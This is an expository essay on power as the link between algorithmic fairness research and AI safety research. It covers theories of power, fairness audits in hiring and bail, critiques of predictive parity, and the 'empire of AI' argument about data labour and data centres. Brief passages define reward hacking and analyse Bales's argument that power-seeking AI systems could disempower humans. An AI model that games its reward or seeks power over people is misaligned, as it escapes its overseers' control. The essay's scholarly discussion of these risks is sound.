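# Power as the link between algorithmic injustice and AI catastrophe

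## What power means and how two research fields came to study it

Artificial intelligence changes who controls decisions, money, information and force. Two groups of researchers study that change, mostly separately. Fairness researchers, many of whom call their field AI ethics, examine how automated systems treat people now, for instance when software sorts job applicants or welfare claims. AI safety researchers examine how advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Some people in each group have independently come to ask who gains control through AI and who loses it.

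A large employer that buys software to score job applications may never read the ones with low scores. A rejected applicant then has nobody to argue with, and if rival employers buy the same product, she will get the same score there. A government might one day replace most of its tax officials, police analysts and military planners with AI systems. Rulers have always needed such people, who could stall or refuse. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that loyal AI systems could weaken or replace the circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on whom a head of state depends. Only the hiring software exists today, but in both cases a few people gain control over what happens to many others, who lose a way to resist. Whether the cases have more in common depends largely on what power means, which social theorists have disagreed about for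 decades.

### Theories of power

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), he defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Because this is a probability, someone can have power even when nobody is resisting. For example, a president whose AI-run police would clear protesters from any square on command has power before anyone protests.

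Robert Dahl, an American political scientist who studied decision-making in New Haven, Connecticut, defined power through a comparison that an observer can try to check. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For example, if a delivery driver works on Sunday only because an app would otherwise lower her rating, whoever set the rating rule has power over her.

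Dahl's critics objected that he studied only open contests. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to issues that never reach a decision, and in 1974 the British theorist Steven Lukes added the shaping of what people want. All three dimensions can occur with the hiring software. Management may overrule a union that objects to the purchase. It may instead sign the contract as a routine IT expense, so that the objection never reaches a meeting. Or applicants may come to regard the score as a fair measure of their worth, so that it never occurs to them to object. This last dimension matters a great deal for chatbots and news feeds, but it is also the hardest to establish, because manufactured contentment can look exactly like agreement. Lukes held that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests, so an observer who says that power was exercised over a contented applicant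 has to claim to know her interests better than she does.

Michel Foucault, the French historian and philosopher, studied how power works where nobody gives orders. *AI Literacy* (2026) summarises his studies of medicine, psychiatry and criminology, which each developed alongside new techniques for classifying, watching and governing people. One result was what Foucault called discipline, in which people who know they may be watched start to correct themselves. Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives the modern example of employers using language software to scan their staff's Office365 messages for rule-breaking. Software can do this with little of the labour and money needed to monitor people by hand.

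*AI Literacy* extends this idea to large language models, whose training text favours formally published sources over oral and marginal traditions, and it treats any such selection as a form of power. That definition may be too broad. If all selection is power, a library catalogue has it too, and the concept no longer identifies what is worrying about a secret police. Lazar (2024), a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes a related complaint in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He says that Foucault finds domination in many social structures but gives little argument for why it is bad or what anyone should do about it.

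The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks the wrong lies in being exposed to another's will. A person suffers domination when someone else could interfere in her life unchecked, even if they never do. The president with the AI-run police may be kind and not deploy them throughout a whole term. On Pettit's view the citizens are still unfree, because their safety depends on the president's goodwill. Lazar does not adopt this standard. He argues that removing every possibility of interference is impossible and that trying to would be undesirable. He also thinks the single ideal of non-domination combines several concerns that explain more when kept apart. He assesses power by the risk of wrongful interference instead. The two views require different evidence, because for Pettit an unused capability is already a loss, while for Lazar much depends on how likely its owner is to misuse it.

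All of these accounts except parts of Foucault's put an identifiable actor on each side. Theories of structural power start from the arrangements that give people their options. Iris Marion Young, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thought of power as a relation rather than something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She also thought that in countries like the United States, domination persists even though power is widely dispersed. Her view is a problem for anyone worried about power concentration, meaning a growing share of control held by fewer actors with fewer checks on them. Breaking up the holdings of a few firms might leave most of the domination that concerned Young in place.

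Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, used the phrase "structural power" to mean the capacity to shape the framework within which others must act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) applies her idea to AI finance, cloud platforms, supply chains and technical standards. A country can use AI in every hospital and ministry without controlling any of these, even though its AI systems depend on them.

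Lazar prefers to keep the word power for agents, though he grants that structures often determine which agents have it. He argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that software has made the distinction between agents and structures less clear. Law and language reach everyone, but no single person can control them. A scheming go-between like Iago in *Othello* has great control but reaches only a handful of people. A search engine or news feed reaches billions, and one executive can alter it, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he had Facebook's feed changed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts. Blame is therefore easier to assign here than for most structural injustice, which results from thousands of uncoordinated choices. Lazar concedes that the effects of such changes rarely match what the designers intended.

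### Mann's four sources and how they convert

The sociologist Michael Mann spent four volumes, published between 1986 and 2013, on where power comes from. He distinguished four sources.

| Source | What it rests on | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological | Shared meaning, norms and ritual | Chatbots and feeds that affect what millions of people believe |
| Economic | Producing, distributing and consuming goods | Owning data centres that other firms must rent |
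| Military | Organised, concentrated lethal force | Drones that do the work of soldiers |
| Political | Central regulation of life in a territory | Software that allocates visas, benefits or police patrols |

One source of power can lead to another. A company that grows rich by renting out computing capacity can spend some of the money on lobbying, and if ministries come to depend on its services, they will hesitate to regulate it. Favourable rules then protect its wealth. Similarly, a party that wins office through skilful use of social media feeds gains command of the army.

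One source of power can't always be exchanged for another. Mann rejected Marx's view that the economy ultimately decides the outcome, and he denied that any other source does. He also disagreed with Weber by separating military from political power, since armies keep some independence even where the state has a legal monopoly on violence. The sociologist Gianfranco Poggi has disputed that separation, but it seems worth keeping for the AI-run government, because a general who refuses an unlawful order can check the ruler only if the army isn't fully under the ruler's control.

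Mann also distinguished despotic power, which a state elite holds over society, from infrastructural power, the state's capacity to carry out its decisions across its territory. AI staff would first raise infrastructural power, for example by collecting more taxes and paying benefits on time. They would also raise despotic power if they obeyed orders that human staff would have blocked.

Other authors divide power differently. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists five forms, splitting roughly what Mann calls ideological power into control over what counts as fact and control over how people interpret the facts. It also treats AI as an actor alongside the state, enterprises and the people. Stead and Hobbs stay close to Mann, with political, economic, coercive and epistemic (knowledge-related) disempowerment. The number of categories matters little. The lists are useful mainly because authors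 who use them have to specify which kind of power has shifted.

### Power over and power to

Weber and Dahl define "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Thomas Hobbes instead described power as a person's present means to some future good, which is "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes one wants. Theorists still argue over whether "power over" is a variety of "power to".

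In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales shows why the difference matters. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other party has lost something by definition. But a party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too. Even power over others need not disempower them when it is legitimate. A good basketball coach decides who trains and who plays, with the team's consent and for the players' benefit.

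A person can gain "power to" while losing "power over". Suppose a translator subscribes to a language model. She can now write a firm letter to her landlord, build a website and illustrate a children's book, none of which she could do or afford before. But the agency that employs her has bought the same model and now needs her for perhaps one job in ten. Last year the agency gave way when she threatened to turn down work unless her rates went up, but this year it ignores the same threat. She can do more than before, but she has lost her leverage, which is the ability to win concessions by withholding something others need. The same could happen to most of a population at once. Figures on how much AI helps people therefore do not show who is in control, and people who lose control are not necessarily worse off day to day.

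Bales uses the distinction to show that a quick argument about AI takeover relies on two different senses of power. According to the argument, AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and whatever power one party gains another loses, so humans will lose power. But the first premise is about "power to" (money, energy, technology) and the second holds only for "power over", so the conclusion does not follow. A defender of the argument has to explain how gaining the first kind of power leads to gaining the second, for example through competition for scarce resources or the use of new abilities to coerce.

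Bales distinguishes three losses that humans might suffer. People are dominated when someone or something has illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life. Disenfranchisement, in his sense, is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. A comfortable, well-fed population could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

### When is power exercised through algorithms justified?

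Power over others is everywhere, in schools and hospitals as well as police stations, and much of it is fine. To judge how much a case matters, Lazar looks at the power's degree, scope and concentration. A bank that can remotely switch off a borrower's car after one missed payment has a greater degree of power over the borrower than a bank that must send a debt collector. Scope is the share of a person's life that the power affects. To illustrate concentration, he cites COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts. No individual could once have influenced bail decisions across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures or the courts, but the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS can do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Small effects also matter if there are enough of them. For example, a nudge that shifts each voter by a fraction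 of a per cent can decide a close election.

Lazar thinks power must be judged by more than its results. Besides asking what it is for, people are entitled to ask whether its holders use it properly (consistently, with reasons given, and open to appeal) and whether they have a right to hold it. He argues that power over others puts their freedom at risk, ranks some people above others, and takes decisions about shared life away from those who share it. A good outcome may outweigh these objections, especially in an emergency, but it does not remove them.

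Lazar's best case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps worked properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple controlled. The companies chose a design that kept contact data off any central database, which protected privacy but also prevented health authorities from combining the data with manual tracing. The companies may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. The case also weakens his argument a little, because the design denied governments a register of who had met whom, and governments may have more ways than companies to abuse such a register.

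In Lazar's view, the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, fails on the same point. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedure careful, but says it has authority only because Facebook decided to create it. He says much the same about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse certain requests is governing the people who use it. Even if every refusal is sensible, the company has addressed only what the power is for.

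Some of these demands do not require a theory of power. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) begins with John Rawls's idea of the basic structure, the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Algorithms now help run those institutions by informing decisions on bail, loans, public housing or welfare. Gabriel argues that the algorithms' owners therefore owe the public a justification that citizens with different values could accept, and that private goals are not enough. A sceptic might conclude that distributive justice already covers the hiring software and that talk of power adds little. Lazar would reply that a fair distribution imposed by people with no right to rule is still a form of authoritarianism.

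### Two fields

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), fairness research and AI safety research both took shape in the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) sums up each field's motive in one word, inequity for fairness research and extinction for safety research.

Fairness research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. It mainly studies bias in data and models, legal responsibility for automated harm, and explanations for the people affected. One strand, critical fairness scholarship, traces unfair algorithms to who owns, designs and deploys them, and treats biased data and error rates as only part of the problem. AI safety goes back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned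 their worries into engineering tasks, such as preventing reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided.

When an AI system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while fairness researchers are more likely to suspect the institution that set it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two further grievances. Fairness researchers say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Researchers on the engineering side complain that a call for justice gives a programmer nothing definite to build. Publishing habits probably widened the gap between the fields, because fairness research has had its own conferences since 2018, while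 much safety work appears as preprints and blog posts.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, split almost evenly between the two fields, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and 59 tried to connect the two, which is what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend for problems that both fields share. A narrow technical paper with no reason to mention the other field would be classed the same way as one that deliberately ignored it, so the 95.4 per cent figure is better evidence of silence than of hostility. Roytburg and Miller likewise found little contact in co-authorship, with 83.1 per cent of collaborations staying within one field.

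Researchers in both fields asked who controls AI. In fairness research, the question came from the critical strand, and the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri put it to the whole field in a 2020 essay. In safety research, it came from people who noticed that even if alignment were solved and AI systems did exactly what they were told, someone would still have to give the instructions.

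## The case from fairness research for asking who controls a system

In 2020 *Nature* published Kalluri's essay "Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair, ask how it shifts power". A year earlier Kalluri had co-written a technical paper on fair ways of representing data, so the criticism came from someone who had worked in the field.

Much of that field compared how algorithms treated different groups. Its best-known case was COMPAS, software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recalls the long academic argument that followed about whether unequal error rates matter. COMPAS did meet another standard, calibration,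 which requires a given score to mean roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Kalluri's question applies whichever standard is right. A court that adopts risk scores changes what the judge, the software company and the defendant can each do, and the defendant may now face a score that she can't understand or challenge.

Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) bring the question into corporate compliance. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, they quote Kalluri to explain a toolkit they built for companies that the European Union's AI Act covers. They think "bias" is too narrow a word because it leaves out problems such as a vendor exaggerating what a hiring tool can do. It also has so many mathematical definitions that engineers struggle to use it. The toolkit's first step is for product managers to justify building an AI system at all. This is a mild application of Kalluri's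 idea, because the managers work for the company whose power is at issue.

### Studying the people who decide

The anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up" by researching elites, whom they had mostly neglected. In *Studying Up* (2020), Barabas, Doyle and colleagues asked fairness researchers to do the same. Their example was pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Researchers usually ask whether the scores are equally accurate across races, but Barabas and colleagues looked instead at the people with authority in the courts.

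*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes a tool that scores judges. It uses court records to predict a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process, whereas ordinary risk tools predict a defendant's "failure to appear" in court. Its makers count any bail decision that keeps someone in jail for more than 48 hours as a failure. This measure is crude because it also counts decisions to detain a dangerous defendant after a proper hearing. Tools that score defendants use crude measures too. Kasy (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that software that uses recorded police encounters as a stand-in for reoffending will reproduce any bias in the policing.

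The Pretrial Justice Institute (2025) reports that from 2021 to 2023 New York City's risk tool recommended release without bail 88 per cent of the time, with no difference by race. Judges followed that advice in 51 per cent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 per cent of violent ones. In the violent felony cases, they released 43 per cent of white defendants without bail, 32 per cent of Hispanic defendants and 26 per cent of Black defendants. An auditor who examined only the software, and not the judges' decisions, would have missed this disparity. The figures don't show whether the cases were otherwise alike, so they are better evidence of where the disparity arose than of why.

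A vendor influences bail decisions only where judges follow its scores, which complicates Lazar's point about the reach of the company behind COMPAS. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used scores strategically to handle competing pressures. A score may therefore make a judge's decision look more legitimate without changing it.

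Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, apply the idea to AI training data. In 2015 Facebook's software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as not real and cancelled their accounts. An engineer might fix this by adding more Indigenous names to the training data. Miceli and colleagues object that Facebook would still decide what a real name is and whether anyone needs to use one.

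They make a similar point about the workers who label data. Many researchers treat labellers' personal opinions as a source of error and design ways to detect and correct them. But labellers typically work under close surveillance for low or piece-rate pay, and apply categories that managers and clients give them. Correcting for labellers' opinions leaves the people who chose the categories unexamined.

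A more accurate system can also be more dangerous. Miceli and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs, which misclassified darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as lighter-skinned men. More varied training photographs might narrow the gap, but face recognition that works equally well on everyone is also a better tool for an oppressive police force. Miceli and colleagues go too far when they say machine learning will "inevitably" perpetuate injustice while powerful organisations control it. Their examples show that this can happen, and they accept that removing bias sometimes reduces harm.

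### What machine learning researchers value

Kalluri also worked with Birhane and colleagues on *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), a study of the field's priorities. They took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences, noting every quality that a sentence presented as desirable.

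Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalisation (working well across different data or tasks) in 89 per cent, efficiency in 84 per cent and novelty in 77 per cent. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no social need, and only 15 per cent made any real attempt to explain how the work would serve one. Two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work might do harm. From the earlier pair of years to the later pair, the share of papers with a company author rose from 24 to 55 per cent, and the share with a big technology firm author rose from 13 to 47 per cent.

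Birhane and colleagues conclude that researchers apply these values in ways that centralise power. Their best example is efficiency, which in these papers usually meant being able to train larger models or use more data. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. A firm with thousands of chips gains more from methods that make larger models and datasets usable than a small university does. Papers that assume access to huge datasets likewise benefit whoever can afford to collect them.

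The counts are more reliable than this interpretation. Pairs of annotators agreed on values 87 per cent of the time, though their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. But counting sentences cannot show whether anyone gained power, and an efficient method may also let a student run a model on a laptop. The sample probably overstates company involvement, because *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers attract significantly more citations. This would distort the level of company involvement more than its rise over time, unless industry's citation advantage also grew.

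The finding that papers rarely mention harm may be out of date. NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020, after the last papers in the sample were published. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) adapted the method to computer science more widely, and its list of ten common values includes one for fairness, privacy and ethics and another for effects on society.

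### How an unequal employer passes a fairness test

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe gave the most precise version of the argument in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). The paper examines predictive parity, a common fairness test. An employer passes if the people she hires from one group are, on average, as productive as those she hires from another.

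Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. In the first group, 80 would be productive, and in the second, 20 would be. The employer can predict perfectly who would be productive and wants only to maximise profit, so she hires exactly those 100 people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Productive applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Hired | 80 | 20 |
| Productive share of those hired | 100% | 100% |
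| Hired share of applicants | 80% | 20% |

An auditor who applies predictive parity finds no unfairness in the fourth row. Let M be 1 for a productive worker and 0 for an unproductive one, and let the wage c be between 0 and 1. The employer maximizes profit by hiring everyone whose M exceeds c, which means all the productive workers and nobody else. The average M among those hired is then 1 in both groups, so the difference between the groups is zero. The proof doesn't depend on the numbers 80 and 20, so the employer would also pass with 99 and 1.

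The employer can fail the fairness test only if she turns away profitable workers out of prejudice, measures productivity wrongly or predicts it imperfectly. Kasy later showed that the same is true of tests that compare error rates. Theorems show that an algorithm generally can't satisfy several of these tests at once, but the conflict disappears when prediction is perfect, because there are no errors to distribute.

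Although no real employer predicts perfectly, the result matters because it shows what the tests treat as ideal. Suppose the employer at first knows only which group each applicant belongs to, and wages are low enough to make hiring from either group profitable. She hires all 200 people and fails the test, because 80 per cent of her hires from the first group are productive and only 20 per cent from the second. With perfect prediction software, she would pass the test by turning away the 100 unproductive applicants, 80 of them from the second group.

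Kasy and Abebe's first objection is that such tests accept any inequality that "merit" explains, where merit means whatever serves the decision-maker. Kasy imagines a company whose software passes over two Black employees for promotion, Lakisha because she is more likely to have children and Jamal because he is more likely to care for elderly relatives. An economist concludes that the software does not discriminate, because it maximises profit.

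They also object that the tests cover only what happens inside the algorithm. In another of Kasy's examples, a university accepts minority applicants with slightly lower predicted grades, to correct for past underrepresentation. An auditor who compares applicants with the same predicted grades will call this biased, even if it makes society more equal.

Finally, the tests compare groups and ignore inequality within them. Suppose workers in one group have productivities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, while half of the other group have 1 and half have 2. An employer who hires everyone with at least 1 gets average productivities of 2 and 1.5, so she fails the test of predictive parity. If a regulator requires her to pass, she can do so by rejecting everyone in the second group with a productivity of 1. This raises that group's average to 2, but its least productive members lose their jobs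 and nobody gains anything.

Kasy and Abebe also ran a simulation with COMPAS data. They compared the actual scores with scores adjusted by one point in Black defendants' favour and one point against white defendants, and with scores that predicted reoffending perfectly. Moving from the adjusted scores to the actual ones brought the program closer to predictive parity, but the estimated gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants grew from about 12 days to about 23. Perfect prediction achieved full predictive parity but left that gap almost unchanged and more than doubled the spread of jail times across all defendants. These estimates assume that the data capture everything that affects both scores and jail time. In their slides for *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making* (2021), Abebe and Kasy call that assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration".

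They would instead ask how an algorithm changes inequality in the whole population, and who picks its objective, the quantity it maximises. They also suggest working backwards from a system's decisions to estimate whose welfare it favours. Measuring inequality is enough to criticise the employer in the table, but asking who picks the objective shows that she had a choice. She could have set the software to look for people who would be productive after six months of training, and perhaps 50 in the second group would have qualified. The applicants had no say in that choice, and the usual fairness tests take it as given.

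### What a decade of fairness work prevented

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks the fairness movement has done very little to prevent harm from automated decisions.

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not yet committed. He cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, a COMPAS with equal error rates would still wrong both Black and white defendants.

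Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test the more basic claim that its product predicts job performance. When German journalists tested Retorio, a program that scores video interviews, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like this could pass a bias audit if it misjudged people of every race and gender equally. Employers mostly use such tools to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. Fairness metrics miss this pattern because they usually measure one system at a time.

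Narayanan's third example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In the 2010s the Netherlands used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and in January 2021 the prime minister and his whole cabinet resigned over it. Narayanan treats the scandal as a failure of appeal rights. Governments that automate fraud accusations often rely on flawed data and give the accused no way to appeal. Such systems lack contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge, change or reverse it. Equal error rates would only have spread the false accusations more evenly. Appeals have limits too, since they come after the accusation and don't stop a system from flagging some families more than others.

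He thinks companies and governments resist appeals largely because of the cost. Appeals need staff, and organisations often automate to employ fewer people. Fairness threatened them much less than systemic reform did, and many adopted the language of fairness under the name "responsible AI".

### The reply from fairness research

Much of the reply comes from Narayanan's own examples. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that was biased against women. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Public scrutiny and legal threats forced such changes, and both work better when critics can point to a measured disparity.

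Some measures also have legal force. In American discrimination law, if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's, this often counts as a sign of discrimination. The employer in the table hires 20 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other, a ratio of 25 per cent, so she would fail this test despite satisfying predictive parity. Kasy accepts that the test belongs to a different family of measures, under which merit does not excuse inequality. But merit can still matter in law, because an employer can defend the disparity as a business necessity.

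Power has no comparable threshold. If a welfare office automates its decisions, claimants may lose the chance to argue their case, caseworkers may lose discretion and ministers may gain control, and there is no agreed way to add up these changes. A company can promise to "shift power" as easily as it once promised to be fair. Narayanan himself finds the structural critics' questions "somewhat blunt", though vital, and says these critics have engaged less with how the systems work. He would rather redesign the whole organisation that uses an algorithm, including its appeals process and the discretion of its staff. He also admits that it is hard to test the common claim that small fairness fixes delay deeper reform.

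### What power explains about discrimination

Asking who has control helps explain which harms get fixed. Vendors submit to bias audits, which cost them little and help sales, but resist validity tests that could ruin the product. Employers can also impose unproven tests on call-centre applicants more easily than on software engineers, because the engineers have more bargaining power, a difference that the software's error rates wouldn't reveal. An engineer with three job offers can refuse to pop virtual balloons for a personality score, while someone who needs any job this month probably can't.

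Power is worse at explaining particular disparities. Kasy describes an algorithm meant to direct extra care to the patients with the greatest health risks. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it used the cost of past care as a measure of need, and costs also depend on income and insurance. The healthcare providers had control over the patients, but the error did not serve the providers' stated aim of finding the sickest people. A statistical comparison of the scores with patients' actual health revealed the problem and suggested a way to fix it.

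After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while Black and white defendants within the same county gained about equally. Neither an audit of the software nor a list of who owned it and who could overrule it would have revealed that the gap came from differences between counties.

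## The case that AI companies act like empires

Most fairness research studies AI systems that are already making decisions about people, but another group of critics starts with the data, labour, land, water and electricity a company needs to build one. They argue that AI companies obtain these resources much as colonial powers obtained gold and cotton, from people in a poor position to refuse, and then decide alone what to build with them.

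The journalist Karen Hao brought the argument to a wide readership in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI that draws on about 300 interviews. Scholars had already developed it. In *Data colonialism*, Couldry and Mejias (2018) argue that taking human life as data continues the logic of colonial extraction. Other critics also object that technology companies profit from records of people's lives, but Couldry and Mejias (2022) write that data colonialism differs because it places that objection within the centuries-old relations between colonialism and capitalism. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) covers the minerals, energy and labour that go into AI, as well as the data.

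### What companies take, and how

| What companies take | From whom | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Anyone whose phone, face or posts leave a record | Terms of service and weak privacy laws |
| Creative work | Writers, artists and programmers | Copying from the web, which American developers defend as fair use |
| Labour | Data labellers and content moderators, often in poorer countries | Outsourcing firms that pay low hourly or piece rates |
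| Land, water and electricity | Towns near data centres | Permits, water rights and exemptions from review |

Much of this is legal, and companies can often choose whose law applies. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes "ethics dumping", which means testing a product abroad because there are fewer safeguards there or because the test would be illegal at home. Its example is the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tried out election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there. The paper adds that the firm meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. The dates only partly fit this account, since Cambridge Analytica worked on the 2016 American election before Kenya voted.

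Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that face recognition companies went to South Africa to collect images of Black faces while critics were attacking the industry for poor accuracy on dark skin. The demand for equal accuracy gave the companies a reason to collect more images. Scholars in South Africa described the surveillance that followed as a digital apartheid.

Empires also need a justification. Hao points out that the British, French and Dutch empires each claimed to be morally better than their rivals and to be civilising the people they ruled. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) for everyone's benefit, and presented itself as the good alternative to Google. In Hao's view, this started a race in which every company could say it had to grow because a worse one might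 win.

### Continuity, resemblance and profit

The word "empire" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One historical argument comes from Mohamed and colleagues, who use the term coloniality for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule and argue that AI companies benefit from them. On this account, labelling work goes to former colonies because colonial rule left those countries poor and their workers badly protected. But most poor countries are former colonies, so a company that cared only about low wages would end up in the same places. A fair test would compare former colonies with equally poor countries that no colonial power ruled for long. Language complicates even that test, because Kenyans can label English text partly as a result of British rule.

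Hao argues mostly by analogy, comparing AI companies to the East India Company, which came to India to trade and ended up governing it. The comparison could be illuminating even if AI companies did not descend from the East India Company.

The remaining claim is that AI companies profit and make the decisions because the people who supply what they need cannot easily refuse. This could be true even where there is no colonial history. Hao herself says that most American data centres go to rural communities, which have far less money and political influence than the companies and may not know that a data centre is coming. If the same thing happens in rural America and in Chile, the weakness of the community explains more than its colonial past.

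### Data work in Kenya

Hao interviewed Mophat Okinyi, who worked in Kenya for the outsourcing firm Sama. OpenAI had hired Sama to help build a filter that would stop its text models from producing violent or sexual material. Okinyi and his colleagues read some of the worst text on the internet, and examples OpenAI had generated with its own models. They had to decide whether each passage was violent or sexual, whether it described abuse, and whether the abuse involved children. At one point Okinyi had a quota of 15,000 items a month, or about 42 seconds per item if he worked 22 eight-hour days.

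Hao says that the work paid $2 an hour, that it broke Okinyi, and that his wife left him and took his stepdaughter. According to Hao, OpenAI responded that such work was necessary for its mission of benefiting humanity.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what the work involved and how it affected some of the people who did it, but finding out what labellers typically earn, in Kenya or elsewhere, would take a survey. Sama's contract also involved unusually disturbing material, unlike jobs such as drawing boxes around cars in photographs. Mohamed and colleagues say that labelling brings flexible work and economic development to some places, but that it also involves very low pay and little concern for working conditions, and that in extreme cases prisoners do it.

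OpenAI's researchers, meanwhile, could earn millions. Hao tells Hendrix that the only reason for this gap is an ideology that ranks some people above others. That is hard to accept, because a leading researcher can take an offer from a rival laboratory, while a labeller in Nairobi may have no comparable job to go to, and his employer can replace him within days. Executives who believed firmly in human equality could still pay $2 an hour if enough people accepted it. Mohamed and colleagues offer a better explanation when they point out that companies can move work to countries where labour is cheap and the law is weak. Labellers who organise for higher pay therefore have to worry that the contract will go elsewhere.

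### Google in Cerrillos

In February 2020 Google obtained environmental approval for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile. The plan let it draw up to 169 litres of groundwater a second for cooling, during a long drought. The municipality and a group of residents went to court. Google then proposed air cooling, and the municipality and 13 residents dropped their claims. Only one resident continued the case, according to Roa Núñez (2026) in *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*.

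She won a partial victory in February 2024, when an environmental court annulled part of the approval. Belaich (2026) explains in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* that the assessment had ignored how climate change would affect the aquifer, which supplies much of the population. Google abandoned the original design that September.

Hao's book made the case famous with a badly wrong figure. She wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as everyone in Cerrillos. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the number, and Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. As written, the document implied that each resident used about a sixth of a litre a day. With the right units, the data centre's maximum draw is 1.045 times the residents'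 use, and the corrected sentence says only that it "could use more water than the entire population".

Masley still thinks this is misleading, because data centres on average use only about 20 per cent of the water their permits allow. *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) puts the true ratio at about 0.22. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on such a discount, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain for 48 per cent more at three existing sites. Semafor reports that Google disclosed a figure of 7.6 million litres a day, which would be a little over half of what the residents use. Any of these amounts might matter in a drought, and the court's ruling did not depend on Hao's comparison, which she published more than a year later.

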